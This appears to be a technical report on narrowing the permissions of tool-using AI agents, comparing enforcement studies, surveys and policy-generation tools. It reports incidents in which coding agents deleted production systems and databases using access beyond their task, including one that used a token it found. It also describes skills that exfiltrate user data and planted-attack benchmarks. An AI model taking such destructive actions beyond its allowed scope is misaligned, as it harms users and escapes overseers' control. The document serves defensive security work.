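- Checking stock levels only reads data, so it has a weight of 1.
- Rescheduling a delivery affects a customer, but staff can reverse it, so it has a weight of 3.
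- Permanently deleting the agent's own saved drafts affects nobody else, but nobody can undo it, so it has a weight of 9.
- Paying a supplier moves money for good, so it has a weight of 27.

The four weights add up to 40. The table compares four possible policies.

| Policy | Unneeded tools left open | Leakage by weight | Needed tools allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow all seven tools | 4 of 4 | 40 of 40 (100%) | 3 of 3 |
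| Block stock, deliveries and drafts | 1 of 4 | 27 of 40 (68%) | 3 of 3 |
| Block supplier payments only | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 (33%) | 3 of 3 |
| Block all seven tools | 0 of 4 | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0 of 3 |

Blocking the three minor tools scores better than blocking supplier payments on a simple count, but worse on the weighted score. The weights are a judgement, and a shop that depended on its drafts might choose different ones.

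Counting tools also misses excess permissions within a tool the agent needs. A refund permit with no upper limit would score perfectly in this table. Ajar therefore tests whole calls, including their arguments. In one of its banking tasks, the agent must raise a standing order for rent to a new amount. An attacker wants the agent to redirect a different standing order, which uses the same tool with different arguments.

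### Damage within the access an agent held

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their cloud spending, failed in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Financial Times linked the failure to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report, engineers let Kiro make changes without oversight, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

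Amazon and its critics agree that somebody had too much access but explain it differently. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. It told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, a repost of the newspaper's text, employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said that the engineers didn't need the usual approval from a second person. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. It rejects the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

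Default deny alone would probably not have prevented the outage. IAM already denies any action that no policy allows, so if the misconfigured role was an IAM role, as seems likely, a policy allowed the deletion. A gateway in front of Kiro would have helped only if it allowed less than the engineer's role did, for example by letting the agent update the environment but not delete it.

In a second, more damaging case, PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing. It found an access token for Railway, the company's hosting provider, on the user's computer and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production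 Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by the founder under the name lifeof_jer, reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

The token gave access to everything in the account. The founder says the company had created it only to manage web domains, and that Railway never warned how much access it gave. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab points out that Railway also offers tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted the volume immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same delay to the API.

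A default-deny gateway would not have intercepted this call, because the agent sent it straight to Railway from the user's computer. A token limited to the staging environment should have stopped it. Keeping the token away from the agent would also have stopped it. If the agent had reached Railway only through a gateway that held the credentials, as AgentCore's does, there would have been no token on the computer to find.

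*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar case, in which a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a live production database during a code freeze (a period when no changes are supposed to be made). The agent had access to the database and misread some empty inputs. A rule forbidding production changes during the freeze would have stopped the deletion, provided the agent had no other route to the database.

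*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security vendor Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents did harm with no attacker involved. It doesn't count the agents that ran without trouble, so it can't show how often agents do harm.

### Connectors that request more than they use

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude reach a user's email, calendar and files through connectors, which request a set of permissions when the user first links an account. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) listed the actions each connector offered and calculated the smallest set of permissions that would cover them. They counted the methods (individual operations, such as reading or deleting a message) each set allowed. Six connectors requested more than they needed.

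| Connector | Methods allowed by the permissions it requested | Methods allowed by the smallest sufficient set | Excess share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT with Gmail | 50 | 32 | 36% |
| ChatGPT with Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 58% |
| ChatGPT with Notion | 32 | 13 | 59% |
| ChatGPT with Dropbox | 44 | 25 | 43% |
| Claude with Google's file storage | 45 | 27 | 40% |
| Claude with Notion | 32 | 29 | 9% |

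ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors could change and delete messages and events, although the interface labelled them read-only. Claude's connector for Google files also had excess access, which came from an optional permission. Other connectors, including Claude's for Gmail, had no excess access.

These figures probably understate the gap, because even the smallest sufficient set has to use the permissions that Google or Notion offers, and each of those can cover methods the connector never calls. The sample is also small, and the companies may have changed their connectors since December 2025.

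### Tool servers and their databases

The highest rate of over-broad requests comes from *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of MCP servers that connect agents to databases. *MAP* searched 10,862 server records and obtained the code of 254 such servers. It compared the database access that each server's setup instructions requested with the operations in its code, using three levels: reading data, changing data, and administering the database. In 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%), the instructions requested a higher level than the code appeared to need.

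Forty-seven servers requested full control of the database, and 31 of those had only operations that read data or add rows. One recommended a superuser account for reading three tables.

The figure describes instructions, not live systems, and a careful administrator may ignore the instructions and create a narrower account. The comparison also leaves out queries that exist only when the server runs. Some servers accept whatever query the model writes, so they may need more access than their code shows. On the other hand, three levels are too coarse to detect a server that needs only one table but can read them all, so some of the remaining 47 servers may also have had too much access.

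Bühler and colleagues studied a wider range of MCP servers, using language models to read the code and documentation of 296 popular ones and list what each needed. Of these, 83.1% needed to make network connections, 74.1% to read files and 49.3% to write them. A server that runs on the user's own computer usually inherits all the privileges of the program that started it, so about half of the servers could normally change the user's files even though they have no need to.

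To check the models' lists, two of the researchers wrote their own for 48 of the servers, and 96.5% of the 816 judgements matched. The estimate of what servers need therefore looks sound for popular ones. The estimate of what the servers can do is less certain, because the study relied on how people usually run them and didn't inspect individual computers.

### Skills that go beyond the request

Agents can also load skills, which are packages of written instructions and code for a particular kind of work. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and looked for actions outside the user's request. One skill, for example, records the user's working sessions and draws a chart of them. When someone asks for the chart, its instructions also direct the agent to send the report, network settings and the user's command history to an outside Telegram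 account.

Their program first maps each skill's instructions and code to find suspicious actions. It then writes plausible user requests, runs the skill, and runs it again with the suspicious action removed. It counts the action as excessive if the request didn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. It flagged 6,590 skills (9.6%) as taking excessive actions. The researchers checked 300 of these by hand and estimated that about 94% of the program's findings were correct.

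The 9.6% for skills and the 81.5% for database servers are compatible. Ma and colleagues counted servers that requested too much access, whether or not they used it, while Wu and colleagues counted only skills that took an excessive action in a test. A skill that could delete the user's files but didn't try to in the test would not be counted. Because some skills did take excessive actions, a permit based on an agent's past actions may include some that it should never have taken. Most of the faults were in the skills' written instructions (5,541 skills) rather than their code (1,498), so reviewing only the code would miss most of them.

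Models can add to the problem by choosing a more powerful tool than they need. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models with a large library of overlapping skills in three subject areas. The models regularly chose skills and tools with more privilege than the task required, and even the strongest models available in May did so at high rates. If the shop's agent has one tool that refunds an order and another that edits any customer's account balance, a team shouldn't assume that the agent will use the refund tool to issue a refund.

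### What security managers report

Surveys cover private systems that researchers can't inspect, but they depend on what managers know and are willing to admit. Teleport (2026), which sells identity and access software, commissioned a survey of 205 senior security and infrastructure staff at organisations with at least 500 employees. Eleven Market Research interviewed them in December 2025, and 70% said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would have.

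In Teleport's headline result, 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI systems reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the privileges needed for the task. Elsewhere, Teleport presents this difference as an effect of restricting privileges, saying that least-privileged access can cut incidents by a factor of up to 4.5.

A single survey can't establish that broad permissions cause incidents. A company that has had an incident has a reason to examine its permissions and conclude that they were too broad, while other companies may never have looked. Companies that use AI more heavily may also have both broader permissions and more incidents. Teleport found that the organisations most confident in their AI had more than twice the incident rate of less confident ones, which suggests that access wasn't the only difference between them.

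The ratio may also rest on very few companies. In the whole sample, 59% of companies had experienced or strongly suspected an incident. If the two groups together made up the sample and answered the same question, the careful group had about 59 members, and its 17% is about ten companies. Five more companies with incidents in that group would have reduced the ratio from 4.5 to about 3.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, the survey's definition of AI in infrastructure included compliance automation and incident detection, so some of the answers may not be about agents that call tools.

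Another survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), covered agents specifically, and nearly half of organisations reported a security incident involving one. Its sponsor, Zenity, sells security products for agents. Both surveys' sponsors gain if buyers believe the problem is serious, which could influence the choice of questions and headlines. The surveys are decent evidence that many managers think their AI systems have too much access, but they don't reliably show how much harm that access causes.

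### Why permissions start broad

Many agents start with access that was granted to a person or another program. Kiro reportedly had its operator's permissions, and a local MCP server has the permissions of the program that launched it. Database servers often accept an existing login that several other programs share. The database then can't give a reporting tool and a maintenance tool different permissions, so the login needs enough access for both.

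People can also get too much access under the opposite arrangement, in which the agent uses its own identity and the user's is lost. AWS lists this as a common mistake because every call then runs with the agent's permissions. Suppose a trainee at the shop may refund up to $50, while the agent may refund anything under $500. If the gateway checks only the agent's identity, the trainee can have the agent issue a $450 refund. Fixed keys make this more likely, since a key stays the same whoever is using the agent. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 29% of 7,973 live servers relied on static tokens or API keys.

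Sometimes no narrow permission exists. An OAuth scope covers a type of operation, such as making transfers, and *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that it can't express the particular transfer the user asked for. Ordinary software has the same problem. *OAuthHub* (2026) describes an add-on that edits the citations in one Google document but requests permission to see, edit, create and delete all of the user's Google Drive files.

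Even when a narrow scope exists, the developer may have little reason to choose it. Google lists the scopes that authorise each method of its 517 programming interfaces, and any one of them is enough. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Google leaves the choice to the developer. A broad scope is more likely to cover the next method the developer uses, so choosing it saves searching again and perhaps asking the user for permission again. Wildcards in cloud roles, like those in several of AWS's samples, save the same kind of effort.

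Nobody knows in advance exactly what an agent will do, a difficulty that ordinary programs mostly lack. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an agent that must prepare a report from some records. It can process the records itself or send them to an outside service, which requires permission to disclose them. An administrator who writes the permits before the first run may allow both. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, describes the usual result as a fixed set of credentials for every tool the role might ever need.

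### Why they rarely shrink

Permissions also accumulate. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more scopes as they gain features but keep those scopes after developers remove the features. Temporary permits can also outlast their purpose. If the shop lets its agent cancel orders during a product recall, somebody has to remember to delete the permit afterwards, because nothing fails if it stays in place.

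Deleting a permission, by contrast, can break something. Removing the recall permit may prevent an accident, but the administrator who removes it takes the blame if another process had come to depend on it. This is another reason to schedule a temporary permit's deletion when creating it, while somebody still knows why it exists.

Zhou and Zhang add that work can continue after its approval no longer applies. An agent may hand part of a task to another agent, which keeps working after the first changes its plan, or a message may wait in a queue while its intended recipient changes. Deleting the original permit won't necessarily stop such work, so the team also has to check permissions when the action takes effect.

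### Starting with few scopes

The official *Security Best Practices* for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lists scope minimisation as a design principle, which addresses the habit of requesting every permission at the start. According to the Claude Code Catalog, an independent guide, a November 2025 update to the protocol supports this by letting a client request further scopes as it needs them.

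In the shop, the agent would start with a scope for looking up orders. When it first tried to issue a refund, the server would refuse and name the missing scope. The program would then ask for authorisation and, if granted it, repeat the call. Descope, which sells sign-in software, advises servers to request missing scopes once per operation and to check scopes separately for each tool. Descope describes this practice as recommended, not required, so a server can follow the protocol and still request every scope on the first day.

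The method keeps an agent from starting with too much access, but its access can still grow because requests add scopes and never remove them. After a month of varied work, an agent with long-lived tokens could hold as much access as one that had requested everything at once. Short-lived tokens help if each new one starts with only the small initial set of scopes.

### The objection from approval fatigue

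The usual objection to narrow permissions is that they interrupt people. According to Zhu and colleagues, Claude asks for approval before every call to a custom MCP server, OpenAI's coding agent Codex asks only before risky actions, and connectors ask once, when the user links an account. Asking every time lets users catch a mistake as it happens, but tired users may approve requests without reading them.

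To estimate the burden, the researchers simulated three months of requests to a Gmail agent from several types of user. Their system asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. Because it asks about groups of related methods rather than each method separately, one simulated user received a quarter as many confirmation prompts. No real people took part, so the experiment could not measure how soon users would stop reading the prompts.

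The result partly supports the objection, because finer permissions did produce more prompts. But the prompts come from asking the user to decide, and a written rule can be narrow without requiring prompts. The shop's permit allows a $450 refund and refuses a $750 one, both without a prompt. A person only needs to be involved when someone has a good reason for a larger refund.

The work then falls on whoever writes and maintains the rules. Language models can do much of the writing. Bühler and colleagues spent $99.25 generating two versions of the permission list for all 296 servers. Getting people to check the lists was harder. The researchers sent them to the developers of 96 popular servers, and 74% never replied.

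## Experiments on what enforcement blocks and what it costs

An experiment on enforcement has to measure both the harm prevented and the legitimate work stopped, as several studies from 2025 and 2026 do. In these studies, a policy that fits the tasks blocks nearly all the forbidden actions in a test. The loss of legitimate work ranges from nothing measurable to about a fifth of the tasks.

### The Redpanda experiment

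In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (August 2026), Millstone, Akidau and colleagues gave agents 71 tasks on mock versions of Jira, which tracks software work, and ServiceNow, which handles requests to IT departments. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Each task was run three times with each of 17 combinations of model and safeguard, for a total of 3,621 trials.

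The enforcement system sat between the agents and the mock services and used Cedar rules that deny by default. It could also narrow a search, drop records from the answer, or remove or mask individual fields.

A trial counted as a "trace failure" if the logs showed any of three events:

- Protected data reached the model.
- An exact protected value appeared in the agent's final answer.
- A forbidden change took effect in the mock service.

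The main comparison was between agents with six data-handling rules in their prompt and the same agents with enforcement added. Agents with neither the rules nor enforcement served as a further baseline.

| Share of trials | No safeguards | Prompt rules | Prompt rules and enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
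| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

With the prompt rules, the agents disclosed less in their answers, but what they read and did hardly changed. A second model that reviewed the agents' messages had a similar weakness, because it acted only after the tools had run. In tests with Sonnet, the trace failure rate with the reviewer was 58.6%.

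Enforcement also remained effective when another model spent up to 15 turns pressing the agent to break the rules. Trace failures occurred in 75% of those conversations without enforcement and in 1% with it.

### Fewer tasks fulfilled, more done safely

With enforcement, the agents fulfilled fewer tasks but completed more useful work safely. Both are true because the two measures count different things.

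A task counts as fulfilled if the agent did what the user asked, even if the policy should have stopped the agent. Safe and useful completion also requires the agent to use the expected tools, cause no trace failure and avoid revealing protected facts in paraphrase.

With prompt rules alone, the agents fulfilled about 79 tasks in every 100 trials, but only 22 of those counted as safe. With enforcement, they fulfilled about 61, of which 59 were safe.

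That is a rise of 37 points, but Millstone and colleagues' main estimate is 21.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). The 71 tasks are variations on 35 scenarios, and the main estimate gives each scenario equal weight so that those with more variations don't dominate. With the same weighting, trace failures fell by 41.2 points, not the 57.4 implied by the table.

Most of the fall in fulfilment may come from tasks that the policy was meant to stop. The policy should have denied ten of the 71 tasks and held two for approval, but the scoring still counted the requested action as work to be done. With enforcement, the agents fulfilled none of these twelve. If they fulfilled all twelve without it, these tasks account for about 17 of the 18 percentage points lost. The rest of the fall, at least about one point, came from tasks that the policy let through, usually after hiding some of the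 data.

### How much a plain gateway would have stopped

Millstone and colleagues added their safeguards one layer at a time, using Sonnet with the prompt rules. Much of the protection came from editing the tools' answers, so a team using AgentCore shouldn't expect a trace failure rate of 0.2%.

| Safeguards in force | No trace failure | Task fulfilled | Safe and useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
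| Control of calls, searches and records | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| The above, and removal of fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| The above, with masked fields and restricted writes | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| The above, with masking of secrets in free text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

AgentCore's permits and forbids belong in the first row, but they do less than it describes. They can refuse a call, and AgentCore can also withhold a whole answer, but Millstone and colleagues note that it doesn't edit the records a tool returns. If the shop's agent is allowed to look up an order, it receives everything the lookup tool returns, including any card details in the notes.

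A refund permit is meant to prevent forbidden changes, which took effect in 5.5% of the trials with prompt rules and in none with enforcement. That row of the earlier table is the relevant one for a team worried mainly about money leaving the business. A team worried about customer data also needs to control what its tools return.

Editing answers takes extra preparation because the gateway needs a description of the fields each answer contains. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source MCP servers declared the format of their output.

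### Reasons for caution about the figures

All four authors work for Redpanda, and the prototype is a simplified version of a system the company runs in production, so they have an interest in a good result. But they fixed the tasks and scoring before the main run and released their code and transcripts, so other researchers can recheck the analysis.

The security figures come from logs and are more reliable than the figures for useful work, which depend on a model's judgement. A second model's judgements of whether the agent had fulfilled the task matched the first's in 87% of cases, and no person settled the disagreements. But the second model's judgements also showed a clear gain of 19.1 points in safe and useful completion.

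The tasks were also unusual in that the policy was supposed to let only five of the 71 through unchanged. The agents fulfilled 90% of those. The authors acknowledge that five tasks are too few to show how often enforcement would disrupt a normal working day.

The test did not cover live services, the full human approval process, or limits that depend on earlier calls, such as a daily cap on total refunds.

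Rules about tool calls also cannot stop an agent from inferring hidden information from what it can see. In four of 1,065 trials with full enforcement, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a visible name and the organisation's usual address format.

### Permissions for a single task

A permit for one task can be narrower than a permit for a role. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested this with 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, each including untrusted text meant to divert the agent.

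Most experiments rerun the agent under each policy. If an agent tries to delete a file in the first run and only reads it in the second, the difference may come from the model rather than the policy. Hagverdiyev avoided this by recording one request from the model and submitting it under every policy.

With broad permissions, the harmful request went through in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases, depending on which of five small open models produced it. Limiting permissions to the task's own actions and resources blocked every harmful request without refusing any of the 2,463 permitted ones. Adding protection against stolen tokens, or moving the decision to an external policy engine, blocked no further harmful requests in this test.

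The zero refusals are partly due to the researcher supplying the correct permissions for each scenario. A refusal can also disrupt the rest of a task. After a refusal, the models chose a safe next step in 54% to 100% of cases, but the main experiment didn't check whether they finished the task.

Writing a policy by hand for every task would be impractical. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) had a model write each policy from the user's request, with any call the policy didn't allow denied by default. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the policy. A solver checks each change, which takes effect at once if it narrows the policy but needs approval if it widens it.

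For example, a user might ask an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. If the list includes posting a summary in a chat channel, someone has to approve a wider policy. Once the agent has found the user's chat name, the policy can narrow again so that messages go only to that person.

In the May 2026 version of the paper, Shi and colleagues tested enforcement on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks. Enforcement cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when every request for a wider policy was approved automatically, as a careless user might do. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. When a person reviewed the requests, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, so the reviewer had little to do.

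In their comparisons, policies fixed at the start did worse on both security and task completion than policies that could change. An older defence that removed whole tools and ignored their arguments also did worse on both. For the shop, this favours limiting refund amounts over either blocking the refund tool or leaving it fully open.

### Where refused work came from

In other experiments, enforcement measurably reduced task completion, and the reduction could be traced to particular rules. Kodathala tested two models on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a policy that allowed payments only to known payees. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80% because the policy blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. This implies that there were only about five ordinary tasks.

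The measured rate of successful attacks was zero for both models, with and without the policy. The policy did block seven calls that the attacker wanted, but Kodathala describes the result as a net loss of usefulness for a model that already resisted the attacks. Shi and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o, an older model that was more vulnerable to attack. The measured benefit of a policy therefore depends partly on the model, but a missing payee blocks a payment whichever model requests it.

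Letting someone approve new payees is better than dropping the policy, because 20 attack cases per model can't rule out a rare success and one bad payment may cost more than many delayed ones.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traced its refusals to a configuration fault. A policy gate judged each action before a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) carried it out. The gate allowed the agent to write to its workspace and a temporary area, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the current session's directory. The gate could therefore approve a task that the sandbox then refused.

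After correction for an error in the test's model of the sandbox, the system refused six of 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%). The gate itself wrongly refused none, so making the two lists agree would help more than loosening the gate. The shop would have a similar fault if its permit allowed refunds up to $500 but its refund function rejected anything above $300.

### Policies written by a model

AgentCore can draft Cedar from plain English, so how often models write the wrong policy matters to a team that relies on this. The best evidence comes from Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, who compared two ways of using the same model, GPT-6-Luna. One was to ask it for the policy directly. The other was their own system, AutoCedar, which works in three stages:

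1. The model splits the written requirements into small statements, and a reviewer approves each one.
2. The program combines these into a target. The target has "floors", which are requests the policy must allow, and "ceilings", which mark the most it may allow.
3. The model writes a policy. Cedar's analysis tools compare it with the target and report whether to tighten or loosen it, and the model tries again.

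The task was to turn 200 written requirements from 43 fields into Cedar policies. A policy counted as correct only if it allowed exactly the same requests as a reference policy. AutoCedar got 178 right (89%), and direct generation got 132 (66%).

Of AutoCedar's other 22 attempts, three didn't finish and 19 produced a wrong policy. These errors mostly ran in the dangerous direction:

- 16 policies allowed requests that the reference denied.
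- Two denied requests that the reference allowed.
- One did both.

The 17 that allowed too much would be the harder ones to notice, since they stop nobody's work.

All 19 wrong policies had passed AutoCedar's checks because the error was already in the target. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets band members download their band's album. If the target records "band member" as a general role, members of every other band can download it too, and no later check will detect the mistake. A team using such a tool should therefore spend its review time on what the requirements mean.

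A second test used 316 access requests based on documents for course registration, conference management and medical records. Here the model also had to invent the policy's vocabulary, such as its types of user and action. With AutoCedar, the vocabulary could express 270 requests, and the policy decided 268 of them correctly. With direct generation, the vocabulary could express 253, and the policy decided only 109 correctly. Direct generation did worst on the medical records, where its categories were too broad to capture distinctions that the rules relied on.

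These results may overstate how well both methods work. A model wrote the English requirements for the first test from precise specifications, so the requirements were clearer than most real documents. The tests also didn't measure how well AutoCedar works when its reviewer is a person.

Models have similar trouble choosing from an existing list of permissions. Zhu and colleagues asked models to pick the smallest set a task needed. Proprietary models succeeded in 70% to 83% of cases, and open models in 20% to 34%. Their system calculates the set instead, which adds 1% to 6% to the agent's running time.

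### A rule set that starts by allowing everything

A model can also translate an agent's instructions into policy. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (June 2026) did this for a medical-records agent in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. They started with 88 safety rules from another research team, which had coded 23 of them by hand. Gemini 3 Pro wrote Cedar policies from the rules, and a second model and Cedar's own tools checked the policies. Another model added rules taken from the other team's software.

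The experiment replayed recorded runs of the agent to see which ones the policies would have blocked. The baseline was the other team's count of unsafe runs under its 23 rules.

| Recorded runs | Unsafe under the 23 hand-coded rules | Blocked by the Cedar policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tasks, basic tools | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Ordinary tasks, tools with the hand-coded rules built in | 0.0% | 55.7% |
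| Adversarial tasks, basic tools | 78.0% | 72.0% |
| Adversarial tasks, tools with the hand-coded rules built in | 0.0% | 85.7% |

Mondl and colleagues attribute the extra blocks to their wider coverage of the 88 rules, which is plausible. But the study doesn't classify the blocks as right or wrong, so none of these figures is an accuracy rate, and they don't show how many policies permit too much and how many permit too little.

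The policies appear strict, blocking 94% to 100% of runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent tried to change a record. The rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before making a change. A hospital may want unconfirmed changes blocked, but an agent that never asks for confirmation could then record nothing. A replay can't show whether the agent would have asked for confirmation after its first attempt failed.

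The rule set begins with `permit (principal, action, resource);`, which allows every request, and then adds `forbid` rules. This suits a source document made up mostly of prohibitions, but, like the insurance example earlier, it gives up default deny. If the translation misses a prohibition, the actions it covered are allowed.

In the published rules, for example, the rule that requires confirmation names four tools for changing records, but the rule against duplicate entries names only three. That rule would not block a duplicate sent through the tool it omits.

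Many of the forbid rules also depend on information about the session, such as which patient the agent has been working on. If a team forgets to connect the component that supplies this information, the rule against opening a second patient's record never applies, and the agent can read both records. The confirmation rule avoids this problem because it blocks changes when the information is missing.

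### The results side by side

The tests used different tasks, models and definitions of harm, so the results in the table can't be ranked against each other. For example, a successful attack is a different outcome from a protected field reaching a model or a policy allowing too much.

| Study | Test | Result for security | Result for legitimate work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Millstone and colleagues | 71 tasks on mock Jira and ServiceNow | Trace failures fell from 57.6% to 0.2% | Fulfilment fell from 79.1% to 60.9%; safe and useful completion rose from 22.0% to 58.9% |
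| Hagverdiyev | 128 scenarios with identical requests under each policy | Harmful requests carried out fell from between 8.9% and 37.8% to zero | No permitted request refused |
| Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Completion about the same |
| Kodathala | AgentDojo's banking tasks | No successful attacks with or without the policy | Completion fell from 100% to 80% |
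| *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* | 54 ordinary tasks and 117 attempts to get round the controls | 7.7% of the attempts allowed | 11.1% of ordinary tasks refused |
| Vatsa and colleagues | 200 policies written from English | 17 policies allowed too much | Three denied too much, one of which also allowed too much |
| Mondl and colleagues | Replayed runs of a medical agent | 72.0% to 85.7% of adversarial runs blocked | 30.3% to 57.7% of runs on ordinary tasks blocked, rightly or wrongly |

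*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed criteria for such tests. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

### Mistakes that the laboratory removes

These experiments mostly measure how well a policy works once someone has set it up properly, but many mistakes in a first deployment occur during setup.

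Millstone and colleagues ran their main test only after the system had passed a series of checks, including one that rejected policies referring to things that don't exist. Such checks are sound practice in an experiment, but they remove the misspelt tool names and similar faults that lock out new users. Hagverdiyev knew every task before setting its permissions, whereas the shop's administrator has to guess what customers will ask for. A trial on mock services also can't detect a missing permission in a live gateway's execution role or a disabled encryption key.

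The experiments also leave out how people react to a refusal. In the field, Mondl and colleagues found that developers may switch off the protection altogether if policies are too narrow. In the laboratory, a refusal counts as a failed task, and no manager demands wider permissions. Vatsa and colleagues did involve 14 people, who preferred AutoCedar's policies in 82 of 98 comparisons, but the participants chose between finished policies and did not configure anything.

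The Redpanda test had an accidental setup fault. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the mock services mishandled the combined search conditions, and in 65 of those trials they applied too wide a filter. Leaving out all 116 trials changed the estimated fall in trace failures only from 41.2 to 40.5 points, so a team that watched only its overall failure rate could easily have missed the fault.

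## Rules for single calls and agents that chain them

Most of the policies described so far apply to one tool call at a time, but an agent finishes a task through a series of calls. One missing permit can therefore stop a task whose other calls are all permitted, and a series of individually permitted calls can have a result that nobody would have permitted.

### One refusal can stop the whole task

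Suppose a task takes 20 calls, and the policies allow each one with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are allowed is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so policies that block only 1% of calls would stop nearly one task in five.

| Chance that each call passes | 5 calls | 20 calls | 40 calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 67% |
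| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 96% |

To finish 99% of 20-call tasks, the policies could wrongly refuse only about one call in 2,000.

Real refusals aren't independent. Suppose an agent runs 100 tasks of 20 calls each, and 20 of the 2,000 calls are wrongly refused. If the refusals were independent, about 18 tasks would fail. If they all fell in one task, only one would fail, and if each fell in a different task, 20 would. A forgotten permit comes close to the worst case, because every task that needs the tool stops when it calls it. A team should therefore count finished tasks as well as refused calls.

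The effect of a missing permission also depends on which step it blocks. If the shop forgets to permit order lookups, the agent stops before it has changed anything. If the shop forgets to permit emails, the agent pays the refund but can't tell the customer, who may complain again and receive a second refund. Running a complete complaint through the policies would reveal either omission.

### Permitted calls that add up to something else

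*Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) gives a sample permit for refunds under $500, much like the shop's. Ten refunds of $499 each satisfy it and pay out $4,990. This can happen without an attack. The agent might repeat a refund because the first reply never arrived, or split a refused $2,000 refund into five of $400.

Brooker, an engineer at AWS, also describes a stronger rule in words: a refund can't exceed the purchase price, and each order gets only one refund. The sample permit enforces neither part, because it doesn't check the purchase price and Cedar has no record of earlier refunds. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that Cedar gives the same answer to the same request whatever happened before. This makes its decisions easy to audit, but it also means Cedar can't limit a sequence of calls.

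Reading data and then disclosing it is another dangerous combination. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a healthcare agent that may read patients' charts and send notifications to an outside system. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent send a patient's data out of the hospital. AWS solves this with a rule that blocks outside calls for the rest of the session once the agent has read a chart. The agent can still send notifications in sessions where it hasn't accessed patient data.

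The same rule would be unworkable for the shop, because its agent looks up an order before nearly every email. The shop's main risk is an email to the wrong person, so a better rule would permit an email only to the address that the order lookup returned. An agent that had looked up two orders could still send one customer's details to the other.

### How a temporal policy uses the past

Temporal policies can express these rules because they take account of earlier events. Their language, Dogwood, adds a `when temporal` clause to Cedar's ordinary `when`. According to InfoQ, Dogwood evaluates the temporal condition against the recorded events and passes the result to Cedar in the context, and Cedar then decides as usual.

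AgentCore records up to three events for each call, as AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* sets out.

| Event | When AgentCore records it | What a policy can read from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `request` | The agent makes an authorised request | The call's arguments |
| `response` | The tool returns successfully | The arguments and the tool's output |
| `error` | A policy denies the call, or the tool returns an error | The arguments |

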